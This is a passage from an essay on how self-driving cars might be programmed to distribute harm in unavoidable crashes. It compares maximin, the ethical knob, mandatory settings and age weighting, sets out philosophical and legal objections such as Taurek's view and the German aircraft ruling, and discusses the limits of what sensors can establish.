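The lowest survival probability is 0.10 if the car stays in the lane and 0.11 if it swerves, so maximin requires it to swerve. Expected deaths are 0.9 for staying in the lane and 0.89 + 20 × 0.5 = 10.89 for swerving. The swerve therefore raises the motorcyclist's chance of survival by one percentage point and adds about ten expected deaths. The tie-breaking step does not apply because there is no tie, and maximin would still require the swerve with 200 people at the bus stop.

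A formula can give priority to the worst-off without going this far. If it counted the motorcyclist's risk at five times its size, for instance, the car would still stay in its lane, because the swerve would save him the equivalent of 0.05 deaths and add 10 among the others. Maximin produces the extreme result because it gives absolute priority to the worst-off person, however small the benefit to them.

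### Leben's defence and his revised tie-break

Leben commented on a draft of Keeling's paper. His book *Ethics for Robots* (2019) defends maximin at more length and changes part of the algorithm, though he presents the change as a correction to his earlier work rather than as a reply to Keeling.

Leben's defence of maximin starts from a disagreement between Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose six people can each receive 10 units of some good, or one of them can receive 120 while the other five get nothing. If you are equally likely to be any of the six, the equal division is worth 10 to you and the unequal one is worth an average of 20. Harsanyi thought a self-interested person behind the veil would choose the higher average. Leben agrees that this would be correct if people knew how many of them would receive each amount, but he prefers a "thick" veil that hides these numbers.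 Behind it, nobody knows whether the unequal division would leave five people with nothing or five million. Without the numbers they can't calculate an average, so he thinks they would choose maximin as the safer option.

This would supply the missing reason for treating the two kinds of probability differently. It also explains why the size of the bus queue makes no difference, since a thick veil hides the size. But the car's software would have counted the people in the queue, and it is hard to see why the designers should discard that count because people in a thought experiment lacked it. Leben answers that hiding the numbers makes everyone's interests identical and so produces perfect cooperation. He argues that maximin leads to cooperation in games where adding up benefits does not. That is a good reason to use maximin when everyone can gain by cooperating, but the motorcyclist and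 the people in the bus queue have no such gain to share.

Even the thick veil might not be enough to justify Leben's rule. In *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Gustafsson argues that self-interested people who can't estimate their chances of being any particular person would not choose Rawls's rule for dividing wealth, which also favours the worst-off. The paper is not about cars, but Leben's defence relies on the same kind of inference.

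The change to the algorithm concerns ties. In 2017, if several people shared the lowest survival probability, the software set them all aside. Suppose a car can hit either one person or five, each with the same chance of survival, and no one else is in danger. With all the tied figures set aside, nothing separates the two options, so the car chooses at random. Keeling noted that leximin, the standard form of the rule, would save the five if the survival probabilities were fully known.

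Leben now accepts leximin, which removes only one tied payoff from each option at a time. After one step, the option that kills five people still has four at the lowest payoff and the option that kills one has none, so the car hits the one person. He changed his mind because the old version could fail to rank an option higher when it was better for someone and worse for nobody. In his example, the payoffs are (1, 2, 2) and (1, 1, 2). The old version sets aside every 1, which leaves only 2s on both sides, so it ranks the options equally. Leximin correctly ranks (1, 2, 2) higher.

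The revised algorithm therefore considers the number of people, but only when the harms are exactly equal. Software that estimates survival from speed and angle of impact will rarely produce an exact tie. If it puts the one person's chance of survival at 0.100 and the five people's at 0.101, the car hits the five. A programmer could create ties by rounding the estimates to one decimal place. This would also keep the car in its lane in the bus queue case, because 0.10 and 0.11 both become 0.1 and the number of people in the queue then decides the outcome. But the size of the rounding step would determine how small a benefit to the worst-off person must be for the car to ignore it, so choosing this technical setting is a moral decision, like choosing the penalty for violating a soft constraint.

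Leben thinks that a car using maximin could in principle multiply survival probabilities by remaining years of healthy life, though he expects public outrage and calls the idea thin ice for a follower of Rawls. In the worked example, adding up lost life-years sent the car into the wall with its 80-year-old passenger. Unexpectedly, the same ages can protect him under leximin. With only 8 years left, he is the worst-off person even if he is unharmed, and the wall would reduce his expected remaining years to 1.6, so the software rules it out. The other two manoeuvres tie at 8 years, so the software compares the next lowest figures. It drives straight on because that leaves a pedestrian with 28 expected years, while the other manoeuvre leaves the cyclist with 21.

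If the software instead compares how much each person stands to lose, the passenger's expected loss of 6.4 years is smaller than a pedestrian's 12 or the cyclist's 49, so the car hits the wall. In his general theory, Leben recommends measuring losses, but his example with healthy life-years uses the years that remain, so a manufacturer would have to decide which measure he meant.

Leben also describes how a car might use maximin in ordinary driving. The software treats the surroundings as a landscape in which the destination is a valley and obstacles are hills, and the car moves downhill. The height of each hill depends on the harm to the worst-off person in a collision there. This turns maximin into another term in a cost function, and Leben accepts that a strong enough goal could override it in rare cases. Gerdes and Thornton made collision avoidance a constraint to prevent such overrides.

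### The ethical knob

The rules described so far leave the decision to whoever writes the software, but Millar wanted the passenger to make it. Every autonomous vehicle Gerdes and Thornton knew of had an emergency stop switch, but a passenger would rarely have time to use it sensibly before a crash. In *The Ethical Knob* (2017), the legal scholars Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed letting passengers decide in advance.

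Their knob would run from altruistic, which favours people outside the car, through impartial to egoistic, which favours the passengers. The manufacturer would provide the knob and make sure the car follows it. The proposal also has a legal motive. Many legal systems don't punish a driver for harming someone else when that was the only way to save his own life. A programmer can't easily claim this defence because he is in no danger. The knob would give the choice back to the person whose life is at risk.

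A simplified version multiplies the passenger's expected harm by a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, and everyone else's by $1 - w$:

$$C(a) = w \, D_{\text{in}}(a) + (1 - w) \, D_{\text{out}}(a)$$

where $D_{\text{in}}$ and $D_{\text{out}}$ are the expected deaths inside and outside the car. In the worked example, the wall costs $0.8w$, the cyclist costs $0.7(1 - w)$ and the pedestrians cost $0.9(1 - w)$. The wall and the cyclist cost the same when

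$$0.8w = 0.7(1 - w), \quad \text{so} \quad w = \frac{0.7}{1.5} \approx 0.47$$

Below this switching point the car hits the wall, and above it the cyclist. The impartial setting is 0.5, so a passenger who turns the knob to 0.45 to be slightly generous has chosen to hit the wall. He can't know this when he sets the knob, because the switching point depends on the probabilities in a crash that hasn't happened yet. If the wall carried a 40% risk of death instead of 80%, the switching point would be about 0.64.

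The knob also can't change the choice between the cyclist and the pedestrians, since $1 - w$ multiplies the cost of hitting either. At the fully egoistic setting, where $w$ is 1, both costs are zero, so the manufacturer would still have to write another rule for the software to choose between them. People sharing a car may also want different settings.

### One setting for everyone

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued against personal settings in *Autonomous Cars* (2017) because they thought these would probably lead to a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each person has a choice that is better for them whatever the others do, but if everyone makes that choice, they all end up worse off than if no one had.

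A simple traffic version works the same way. Suppose that in every dilemma, the car must kill either its one passenger or two pedestrians. You are equally likely to be any of the three people. Your own car's setting affects you only when you are the passenger. The table gives your chance of dying in a dilemma.

| Your car's setting | Other cars minimise deaths | Other cars protect their passengers |
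|---|---|---|
| Minimise deaths | 1/3 | 1 |
| Protect you | 0 | 2/3 |

You are safer if your car protects you, whatever other people's cars do. If everyone chooses on that basis, each person's risk is two in three, but it would fall to one in three if the law made every car minimise deaths. People might refuse to buy such a car if they had the choice and still be better off if everyone had to have one. Gogoll and Müller concluded that a mandatory setting is in people's own interest, even though their car might sacrifice them.

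The argument depends on people being about equally exposed. If you are the passenger in a share $p$ of your dilemmas, your risk is $p$ when all cars minimise deaths and $1 - p$ when all cars protect their passengers. The mandatory setting helps you only if $p$ is below one half. It would raise the risk from 0.1 to 0.9 for somebody who drives everywhere and is the passenger nine times out of ten, and lower it from 1 to 0 for somebody who only walks and cycles. Unanimous agreement requires assuming that people don't know how they will travel, which brings back a veil of ignorance. A government could still impose the setting because it saves lives overall, but that argument doesn't rest on self-interest.

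A law could also avoid the prisoner's dilemma without abolishing the knob, by capping $w$ at 0.5 and leaving people free to choose any lower value. The dilemma arises from settings above 0.5, at which passengers shift risk to others. A cap fits Leben's view that a machine should respect a person's wish to accept a loss to themselves. Before a journey, passengers can consent to such a loss for themselves but not on a cyclist's behalf.

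The case for a common rule also does not establish that the rule should minimise deaths. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that a car in a dilemma should not swerve if swerving would impose risks on others. A legislature could make that rule mandatory too, which would stop owners from choosing selfish settings. The rule would forbid the swerve into the child, even though that manoeuvre is expected to cause the fewest deaths.

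### The choices compared

The rules divide the worked example between all three manoeuvres, and they need different information to do it.

| Rule | Manoeuvre chosen | What the software needs |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise expected deaths, by choice or by law | Left, into the cyclist | The number of people at risk and each one's chance of death |
| Gerdes and Thornton's three rules | Right, into the wall | The type of each obstacle |
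| Leben's maximin rule | Straight on, into the pedestrians | Each person's chance of survival |
| Ethical knob, $w$ below 0.47 | Right, into the wall | Expected deaths inside and outside the car, and the passenger's setting |
| Ethical knob, $w$ above 0.47 and below 1 | Left, into the cyclist | The same |

The rules also differ in how easily an error changes the car's choice. If the car minimises deaths, a small error in the pedestrians' risk is enough. Maximin tolerates a much larger error in this case, because the pedestrians' risk would have to exceed 0.7 before the car changed course, but when survival chances are nearly equal, a tiny error would change its choice too. The three collision rules don't use these probabilities, but they depend on the software recognising the cyclist. If it mistakes the child on the bicycle for a bicycle with no rider, it treats her as an object like the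 wall, and the car may swerve into her.

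## Philosophical objections to weighing victims

The rules compared so far differ in what they have a car measure, but under each one, someone decides in advance how the software will choose who bears the risk. Philosophers and lawyers have raised five main objections to this. One applies only to qualifying, and a manufacturer could accept it and still count victims. The other four apply to counting too, and some also apply to rules such as maximin, which never adds up deaths.

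### Letting numbers settle who dies

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, published in 1977, the American philosopher John Taurek imagined six people who will die without a certain drug. One of them needs the whole supply, and the other five need a fifth of it each. Most people would save the five. Taurek would toss a coin, as long as he had no special tie to any of the six. His argument runs roughly as follows:

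1. A death is a loss to the person who dies. If five people die, each of them loses one life, and nobody suffers a loss five times as great.
2. Losses to different people don't add up to a larger loss unless somebody suffers the total.
3. So the five have no larger loss on their side that could outweigh the loss to the one.
4. Someone who cares equally about all six should therefore give each of them the same chance.

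A car could follow this advice, but drawing lots between the manoeuvres with equal odds would not be enough. In the worked example, that draw gives each pedestrian a 10% risk of death, the cyclist 23% and the passenger 27%. To make the risks equal, the software has to load the dice, so that it picks the deadlier manoeuvres less often:

$$q_{\text{straight}} : q_{\text{left}} : q_{\text{right}} = \frac{1}{0.3} : \frac{1}{0.7} : \frac{1}{0.8}$$

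The car then drives straight on about 55% of the time, and swerves left 24% of the time and right 21%. Each of the five people faces a risk of death of about 17%. The expected number of deaths is 0.83, compared with 0.7 for a car that minimises deaths. Over a thousand such crashes, equal chances would lead to about 130 more deaths.

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) gives a well-known answer to Taurek, drawing on Kamm. With one stranger on each side, tossing a coin is fair. If a second stranger joins one side and you still toss the coin, his presence has made no difference to what you do, and he can complain that you ignored his life. This is a good argument for counting people when the harms on the two sides balance to begin with. Crash software will rarely find such a balance, which is also why leximin's tie-break seldom helps.

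German law restricts counting victims for a different reason. In the leading case, *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) struck down a law that allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked plane if the hijackers meant to use it as a weapon against people on the ground. The court reasoned that human dignity forbids the state to treat a person as a mere object. The passengers and crew can neither escape nor influence what happens to them. By shooting, the state would decide on its own whether they live and would kill them "as a means to save others". The court concluded that no statute may authorise this, even to protect a larger number of people.

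The judges also called the idea that passengers consent by boarding "an entirely preposterous fiction". They rejected the defence that the people on board were doomed anyway, partly because officials on the ground would be acting on suspicion, and partly because dignity does not depend on how long someone has left to live. But they saw no dignity violation in shooting down a plane that carried only attackers, since attackers are responsible for what they have set in motion.

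The court uses "means" more broadly than Thomson does. The air force would have had to shoot down the plane even if it had no passengers, so their deaths do nothing to save the people on the ground. In Thomson's loop case, by contrast, the man's body stops the trolley. The court still held that the state would be using the passengers as a means. A manufacturer therefore can't get around the ruling by pointing out that when a car swerves and hits a cyclist, the collision with the cyclist does nothing to save anyone.

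German criminal lawyers had a version of the trolley problem before Foot. The German legal scholar Antje von Ungern-Sternberg (2019), in *Tod durch Algorithmus?* ("Death by Algorithm?"), recounts Hans Welzel's 1951 case of a railway official who diverts a runaway goods wagon from a crowded passenger train onto a side track, where it kills three workers. Welzel thought the law should excuse the official. He was in effect defending doctors who had taken part in the Nazi "euthanasia" killings and claimed they had saved many more patients by selecting some to die. German lawyers have largely accepted that such an excuse exists, but the prevailing view seems to limit it to cases where the people sacrificed were already in the same danger as those saved. It would not cover a swerve into the cyclist in the worked example, who is safe until the car turns. An excused act is also still unlawful, so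 the excuse does not permit a programmer to plan it.

### The argument from everyone's prior risk

The most promising reply to both Taurek and the court appeals to people's interests ex ante, meaning before the accident, when nobody knows who the victims will be. *Selbstfahrende Autos und Trolley-Probleme* ("Self-Driving Cars and Trolley Problems"), by Hevelke and the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin (2016), makes this argument. As von Ungern-Sternberg summarises it, a moral rule should serve the interests of everyone it affects, judged in advance. A rule that minimises deaths raises each person's chance of surviving on the roads, so everyone has a reason to accept it beforehand, including the people who will later die because of it.

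In this argument, each person compares only their own risk under one rule with their own risk under another. Nobody has to add up losses across people, so Taurek's first two premises can stand. Von Ungern-Sternberg uses the argument to distinguish crash software from the law on hijacked aircraft. In her view, that law interfered directly with particular people's right to life, whereas a rule for cars distributes the general risks of driving so as to protect as many lives as possible. She adds that leaving the car on its course is also a decision, and one that endangers whoever is in front of it. German law also takes the number of victims into account elsewhere, for instance when courts punish several killings more severely than one.

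Her distinction is less clear than it looks. Parliament also passed the aircraft law before anyone could name the passengers, and that law too might have lowered the average citizen's risk of dying in an attack. When the car swerves, the cyclist is as identifiable and helpless as anyone on the plane. The remaining difference, which may matter to a constitutional court but does not matter to the cyclist, is that a state official would order the shot, while a manufacturer's software steers the car.

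The other difficulty is that people's risks are unequal. Suppose a town of a million people has ten dilemmas a year, and in each a car can stay in its lane and kill five pedestrians or swerve and kill one cyclist. Always staying in the lane would kill 50 people a year, and always swerving would kill 10. The argument works if everyone walks and cycles as much as everyone else, because swerving then lowers each person's annual risk of dying this way from 50 in a million to 10 in a million.

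Now suppose that only 100,000 people cycle and that they never cross the road in groups. If cars swerve, the annual risk for everyone else falls from about 56 in a million to zero, but a cyclist's risk rises from zero to 100 in a million. Cyclists have no self-interested reason to accept that. Hevelke's paper treats a higher risk for certain groups as a central problem with such programming. The German ethics commission on automated driving, discussed later, made it a condition that the programming lower everyone's risk equally.

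A defender could answer that cyclists still gain from self-driving cars overall. Perhaps human drivers used to kill 30 cyclists a year, and now only 10 die, all in dilemmas. But the fair comparison is between the same cars with and without the swerving rule, and without it none of those 10 would have died. So the ex ante argument supports counting victims to the extent that each person is sometimes in one position and sometimes in another. Where people stay in the same position, a town could still choose the swerving rule because it saves 40 lives a year, but Taurek refused to accept that kind of total as a reason.

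### Ranking people by age

Lin's choice between hitting an eight-year-old girl and an 80-year-old grandmother is a clearer test of weighing victims by their personal characteristics, because there is one victim on each side. Lin mentions that the girl has years ahead of her and is more innocent than almost any adult, and that the grandmother might even insist on being sacrificed. He still rejects sparing the girl for these reasons, because treating people differently by age is discrimination unless age is relevant to the decision. Age is relevant when a film director casts a child's part, but he thinks it isn't relevant to whose life a car should protect. Hitting the grandmother because she is old would therefore be wrong in the same way as hitting her because of her race or religion.

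Lin also cites the professional code of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, whose more than 430,000 members pledge not to discriminate based on age and other features. A member who programmed a car to weigh victims by age would break that pledge, but the code doesn't show that the pledge is right. Lin isn't comfortable with the alternatives either. Refusing to swerve kills both people, and choosing at random ignores any reasons there might be to choose one person over the other.

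Defenders of an age criterion can reply that health services already use life-years to allocate care. Many use the quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), which counts a year in full health as 1 and a year in poor health as less. If a health service may prefer a treatment that yields 40 QALYs to one that yields five, it seems inconsistent to forbid self-driving cars from using the same calculation.

The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because health services mostly use QALYs to decide which treatments to fund, not which of two patients to treat. Doctors who must choose between patients often use other criteria. Von Ungern-Sternberg lists urgency, the prospect of success and waiting time for donor organs, and the chance of survival for triage after a disaster. The chance of survival corresponds to the probability in a harm formula, not to a weight for the years a survivor would live. Using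 QALYs in funding decisions is also controversial. The US Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare officials from using research in coverage decisions in a way that values extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person less than extending someone else's.

Doctors allocate help, whereas a car injures people. A patient who doesn't get a kidney dies of kidney disease, but the cyclist in the worked example would die because the car turned towards her. In Foot's terms, a hospital chooses how to fulfil a positive duty, which gives it a freedom it would not have if it were choosing whom to harm. Lin's case is a partial exception. The girl and the grandmother will both die if the car does nothing, so steering away from one of them resembles giving the last ventilator to one of two patients. The health care comparison fits that situation best and fits worst when the car would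 turn towards someone who was safe.

Age differs from race in that everybody who lives long enough is both young and old, so a rule that favours the young could treat people equally over their whole lives. In 1997 the health economist Alan Williams defended a version of this idea, the "fair innings" argument, which holds that someone who has already lived a normal lifespan has a weaker claim to more years. Von Ungern-Sternberg counters that an 18-year-old and an 88-year-old each have one vote, even though the 18-year-old will live with the results of an election much longer. German courts likewise don't punish the killing of a young person more severely than the killing of an old one. She concludes that German law prohibits weights based on age, and that this binds private programmers as well as the state.

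A further problem for anyone who uses the ex ante argument to justify counting victims is that it seems to justify counting their remaining years too. If you were equally likely to be any of the five people in the worked example, with the remaining years assumed earlier, you would expect to lose 9.8 years of life if the car swerved into the cyclist, 7.2 if it drove straight on, and 1.3 if it hit the wall. If you cared about how long you live, you would choose the wall in advance, which means choosing a formula that ranks people by age.

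Von Ungern-Sternberg rejects this step on the grounds that counting doesn't systematically favour any type of person, since chance determines whether someone belongs to the larger or the smaller group. The cyclists in the imaginary town are a counterexample, but their disadvantage is a side effect of a rule that values their lives equally. Weighting by age, by contrast, explicitly treats an old person's death as less important. Rejecting such weights while still counting victims requires a principle of equal status as well as an appeal to everybody's prior interests.

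In their 2025 book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair use the human right to equality to settle a disagreement between moral theories about age. According to *Enter Technico*, Hölzer's 2025 review of the book, they find that Kantians forbid any distinction by personal features, while utilitarians would favour the young because they have more years to enjoy. In most jurisdictions, the right to equality includes a ban on age discrimination. Hölzer objects that this right may add no new moral reason, since it could rest on the same idea as the Kantian theory. It does add legal authority, which is useful to a legislator even if it doesn't persuade a utilitarian.

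The objection still allows software to use age to predict injury. Von Ungern-Sternberg quotes crash research in which a driver of 70 was three times as likely to die as a driver of 20 in a comparable collision, and a woman 28% more likely than a man of similar age. She thinks software may use such figures, because otherwise it would underestimate the danger to women and older people. Using them often shifts harm towards the young. Suppose a car must hit either a 20-year-old driver, who would die with a probability of 0.2, or a 70-year-old driver, who would die with a probability of 0.6. A car that minimises expected deaths hits the 20-year-old. If the drivers have 60 and 15 years left to live, the expected losses are 12 and 9 life-years, so a car that minimises lost life-years hits the 70-year-old.

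To limit this effect, von Ungern-Sternberg wants the software to treat risks within a certain range as equal. She leaves open whether the range should cover a difference of 10%, 25% or 50% between a man and a woman. Given the 28% figure, the car would steer towards the man if the range were 25%, but treat the two alike if it were 50%.

### The dispute over the trolley analogy

Lin's case and Welzel's both stipulate what will happen. Critics of the trolley problem argue that this makes such cases a poor guide to programming. Nyholm and Jilles Smids made the argument in 2016, and Nyholm restated it in his survey. In a trolley case, one person faces a single choice, knows who will die, and considers only a few morally relevant facts, with no question of legal responsibility. People who program a car have only estimates of the risks and are planning for situations they can't foresee in detail.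 They also have to consider everything that matters in real traffic, including who will be liable. If these differences affect what is right, a verdict about a trolley case doesn't tell us what the car should do.

Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, reply that a thought experiment can include the missing features. One can describe the liability rules the bystander faces, or give the switch only an 80% chance of working, and then ask again what he should do. The method still works even if these details change the answer.

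Their own objection concerns machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from examples instead of following steps that a programmer wrote. Someone has to decide how many of the training examples should be crash dilemmas. Adding more may improve how the car handles dilemmas but make it worse at ordinary driving, or even lead it into more crashes. Suppose a fleet trained only on ordinary driving kills 100 people a year, four of them because a car hit a group instead of a single person. Adding dilemmas to the training saves those four, but worse ordinary driving kills ten others. Anyone who wants to save the most lives should then leave the dilemmas out, even though the car will sometimes hit five people instead of one.

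So even if the trolley case supports saving the most lives, it doesn't follow that the car should save the larger group in every crash. The argument depends on the trade-off being real, which is an empirical question. The trade-off is most plausible for a car that learns its steering from examples. Where engineers write a separate planner with an explicit cost function, they can add a rule for dilemmas without retraining the rest, but a false alarm could still trigger the rule when there is no dilemma.

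Johannes Himmelreich raised a different objection in *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018). Trolley cases require a car that has too little control to avoid a collision but enough to choose whom to hit, and he thought these assumptions conflict. He also thought trolley cases encourage people to give a moral answer to a partly political question, since people who disagree about ethics still have to share the roads. He recommended studying everyday situations instead, such as approaching a crosswalk or making a left turn. A small choice about speed at a crosswalk affects many people because every car in the fleet repeats it.

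Himmelreich's objection is a good reason not to base a formula on dramatic crashes, but it doesn't count against formulas for ordinary risk. A car that slows down at crosswalks still trades its passengers' time against a pedestrian's risk, and someone has to decide how much each counts, as Google's inventors did for a car edging out from behind a truck.

Tafani, in *Dilemmata der Maschinen* ("Dilemmas of Machines"), objects to taking the tram case out of its original context. Foot used it to test the doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes intended harm from merely foreseen harm. Tafani thinks that thought experiments are good for testing a doctrine but become misleading when people use them in an unsuitable setting. She prefaces her article with Abraham Kaplan's law of the instrument: a child with a hammer will find that everything needs hitting.

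In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2020), Keeling rejected four arguments for dismissing these cases, including the claims that such crashes won't happen and that the moral differences are too great. He thought the cases could still inform the ethics of self-driving cars. Lin similarly argues that cases can be artificial and still useful, like the experiments that sent spiders into space, where they don't live, to see how they would spin webs without gravity.

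One such experiment is what Paulo and Kirchmair call the Microcar case. An empty self-driving car with failed brakes is heading for five pedestrians, and the only way to stop it is to send a small self-driving car with one passenger into its path. They think that a car may swerve away from a larger group toward a smaller one, but that nobody may sacrifice the passenger in the small car. A formula that only counts deaths can't distinguish these two cases, just as it can't distinguish Thomson's surgeon from her bystander. If Paulo and Kirchmair are right, a network that can steer other people's cars needs a constraint against using them as barriers, and its designers could discover this without knowing how likely such a crash is.

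Hölzer, a doctoral researcher who also works on driving ethics for Mercedes-Benz, doubts that these findings can guide policy. Paulo and Kirchmair defend trolley cases by setting probabilities aside, but later tell policymakers that "probabilities matter". Hölzer replies that a useful rule has to settle how probabilities matter morally before a crash, and how to compare injuries of different severity. Suppose a car can either kill one person for certain or expose 30 people to a 5% risk of death each. Counting favours killing the one, since exposing the 30 leads to 1.5 expected deaths, while maximin favours exposing the 30. A trolley case with certain outcomes can't be used to choose between the two rules, although one of Basl and Behrends's modified cases could at least present this choice.

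Hölzer also notes that in 2008, more than 20 years after her best-known paper on the subject, Thomson gave up the view that the bystander may turn the trolley. He thinks engineers should be slow to build swerving into cars if philosophers can't explain why turning the trolley is permissible. He concludes that a car should brake by default, because a swerve adds risks that nobody can predict, such as other drivers' reactions. He adds that most real dilemmas would probably start with somebody breaking the traffic rules, and that it would be questionable to make law-abiding people suffer for it.

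Braking by default is sensible when the car can't estimate the effects of a swerve. But it still distributes risk, by leaving it with the people in the lane, who may include a child too young to know the rules. Like Bendel's decision tree, it works badly once the brakes have failed. Von Ungern-Sternberg mentions a similar rule that confines the car to its lane like a train on rails, which would make crashes more predictable and pavements safer. In her view, German constitutional law allows this rule but doesn't require it.

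### Whether judgement fits into rules

The disputes so far concern which rule a car should follow. A more general objection is that no list of rules can capture human moral judgement. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made this objection in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), which is mainly about autonomous weapons. They argued that moral judgement requires abilities a machine can't have, such as moral imagination or seeing a fact as a moral reason, so a machine can't replicate it. They added that even if a machine's choices matched a good person's, it would not be making them for the right reasons.

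Bendel likewise remarked that morality is more than measuring. Tafani quotes an opposing view from Susan Leigh Anderson, one of the founders of machine ethics, who wrote in 2011 that the field depends on the conviction that people can make ethics computable.

Von Ungern-Sternberg suggests that a car could direct unavoidable harm towards a road user who has broken a rule, such as a pedestrian crossing on a red light. This seems fair if the pedestrian was in a hurry, but unfair if she ran into the road to pull back a toddler. A programmer can add an exception for rescuers, and then another for people who only pretend to be rescuers, but a sensible person recognises these cases without a list. If moral judgement works this way, any finite formula will sometimes give an answer that the people who wrote it would reject.

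Some lawyers make a related argument from dignity against autonomous weapons, and von Ungern-Sternberg asks whether it also applies to cars, because an algorithm might reduce people to numbers. She thinks it doesn't, because the law already contains general rules about who lives and who dies. These include the criteria for donor organs, for police shootings that save a hostage, and for conscription, such as the lottery the United States used to choose soldiers for Vietnam. Her examples show that a written rule can respect people's equal right to life, as long as its criteria do. However, they involve more human judgement than a crash does, since a doctor or police officer still applies the rule to each case.

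Supporters of harm formulas usually reply that programmers have to specify some behaviour in any case. This shows only that there must be a rule, and "brake and stay in the lane" is a rule that does not require comparing victims. To justify a harm formula, its supporters must also argue that it would produce better or fairer results than a simple rule, despite the cases it gets wrong.

The objection is also less damaging if nobody claims that the car is exercising judgement. The designers can use their own judgement when they write the rule. Purves and his colleagues would be right that the car doesn't act for moral reasons, but neither does a driver who swerves by reflex. The car can't respond to a feature that nobody foresaw, such as the rescuer in the road, but human drivers can rarely do so either in a crash that lasts a second or two.

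Machine learning, which Goodall proposed for his second phase, doesn't avoid the problem of codifying moral judgement, according to a 2025 paper by Leon Sütfeld and colleagues that Hölzer cites. Programmers can train the car without writing down a rule, but a regulator has to test the software against "a precise definition of what constitutes ethically acceptable behavior" before approving it, and nobody has yet found such a definition.

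### Who chose the weights

The fifth objection is that a harm formula can hide who is responsible for how it distributes harm and whether anyone had the authority to choose. Every weight in the formula is a value judgement, but the result appears as the output of a calculation. A programmer, a manager, a supplier or an insurer may have made that judgement, and an injured cyclist can't tell which. Even if she finds out, she may ask who gave that person the right to decide how much her life counts.

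In a talk on automated driving, the German transport writer Martin Randelhoff said that computers are good at applying fixed criteria, but that a human being "with absolute moral authority" has to determine beforehand which reaction is right. No such person exists. Lin warns that engineers who set the values in a "moral bubble" are unlikely to reach results that society will accept.

Letting owners choose the settings would make it clear who made each decision. Nyholm notes that it might also make it easier to hold owners responsible for the results. But Lin has called it a "terrible idea", because someone could choose settings based on a racist ideology. Nyholm suggests a middle way, similar to a cap on the ethical knob, in which people may be more altruistic within legal boundaries, though someone would still have to set those boundaries.

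Criminal lawyers disagree about whether self-driving cars leave a gap in responsibility. Von Ungern-Sternberg wrote in 2019 that it was still unclear whether programming or using such software could be a crime. Wörner, in *Der Weichensteller 4.0* ("The Switchman 4.0"), argued that existing doctrine can deal with the programmer without adjustment. In her view, duties not to harm people don't conflict, even for someone programming a car. If she is right, a programmer can't defend a planned swerve by claiming to be in the position of Foot's driver, whose duties not to harm people do conflict.

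The best reply to this objection is that a formula can make responsibility easier to see. Anyone can read a number in a table and dispute it, whereas a driver can't list the values behind a reflex. Readers of Google's patent, for example, can compare the penalty for an awkward right turn with the penalty for hitting a pedestrian. If a manufacturer published such a table for a real car, with the names of the people who approved it, the public would know more about that car's priorities than about any human driver's.

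Outsiders can inspect a car's weights only if the software has explicit weights and the manufacturer publishes them. A company may treat them as a trade secret. Software that learned to steer from examples may have no separate number for a pedestrian's life, so inspectors would have to infer its priorities by testing how it behaves. Publishing the weights also doesn't give a company the authority to set them. It may openly value its customers' lives three times as much as pedestrians' lives, but the pedestrians never agreed to that.

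Von Ungern-Sternberg concludes that the legislature should choose the criteria, because they affect the right to life and because the market rewards self-interest. In her examples, passengers would buy protection for themselves, and an insurer that wants to keep its payments low would prefer a car to hit the cheaper of two vehicles, which would shift crashes towards poorer owners. The insurer could introduce this bias without intending to discriminate, simply by using repair costs, which look like a neutral measure of damage.

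A parliament has the authority that a programmer lacks, but it would have to be unusually specific. Von Ungern-Sternberg asks whether a 50% risk of severe injury, such as brain damage, is worse than a 10% risk of death. Let $h$ be the weight of brain damage, with death counting as 1. The risk of brain damage is worse if

$$0.5h > 0.1, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad h > 0.2$$

A statute that only ranks life above health doesn't settle whether brain damage counts for more or less than a fifth of a death. If the legislature doesn't set a number, someone at the manufacturer will have to, and that number will determine which of two people the car hits.

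## Practical objections to calculating harm before a crash

Even if a parliament fixed every weight in the formula, the car would still have to estimate the other inputs in very little time. At 50 km/h, it travels about seven metres in half a second. In that time, the software would have to work out who is nearby, where each person will be when the car arrives, how fast it would hit them, and how badly the impact would injure them.

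### What the sensors can establish

Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, gives an example from ordinary driving. A car estimates a 90% chance that a pedestrian is on the pavement ahead, a 70% chance that she will run into the road if she is there, and a 2% chance that a vehicle is in its blind spot. If staying in the lane means hitting her whenever she runs out, the risk of hitting her is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, while the risk of hitting a vehicle by changing lanes is 0.02. The car should therefore change lanes unless hitting the vehicle would be more than 31 times as bad. This margin is so wide that errors in the estimates hardly matter. In a dilemma, the expected harms of the options are often much closer, and the car needs more information about the people involved.

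The philosopher Rebecca Davnall doubts that a self-driving car can calculate harm before a crash. In *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (2019), she points out that a car's sensors see a crowd from the side, so a car that detects two figures on the pavement may be unable to tell whether a third is standing behind them. Age is hard to judge from appearance, clothes hide how sturdy someone is, and an illness can make a sober person stagger. People also react to the car, so if it swerves to avoid schoolchildren who have run into the road, the children may jump back onto the pavement and into its path.

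In an early blog post, *Enough with the Trolley problem, already*, Brad Templeton expected self-driving cars to be worse at recognising people on the pavement than on the road, because engineers do most of their testing in the places where cars are supposed to drive. But a car needs good information about the pavement to decide whether to swerve onto it.

Templeton also thought it would be hard for a car to tell a child from a short adult. A reader replied that cars would soon have to do this anyway, to slow down near children. Templeton answered that a car that slows down for a short adult does very little harm, but a car that kills its passenger to save a "child" who turns out to be an adult has made a terrible mistake even by its own rule.

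Davnall was writing about the sensors of 2019. Better ones could narrow some of these gaps, for example in estimating age or recognising people beside the road. But a better camera still couldn't detect someone hidden behind another person, or determine what a frightened child will do next. Davnall considers letting cars use street cameras to check their count of people, but every passing car would then need access to the footage, which would reduce everyone's privacy.

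### A modest error changes the choice

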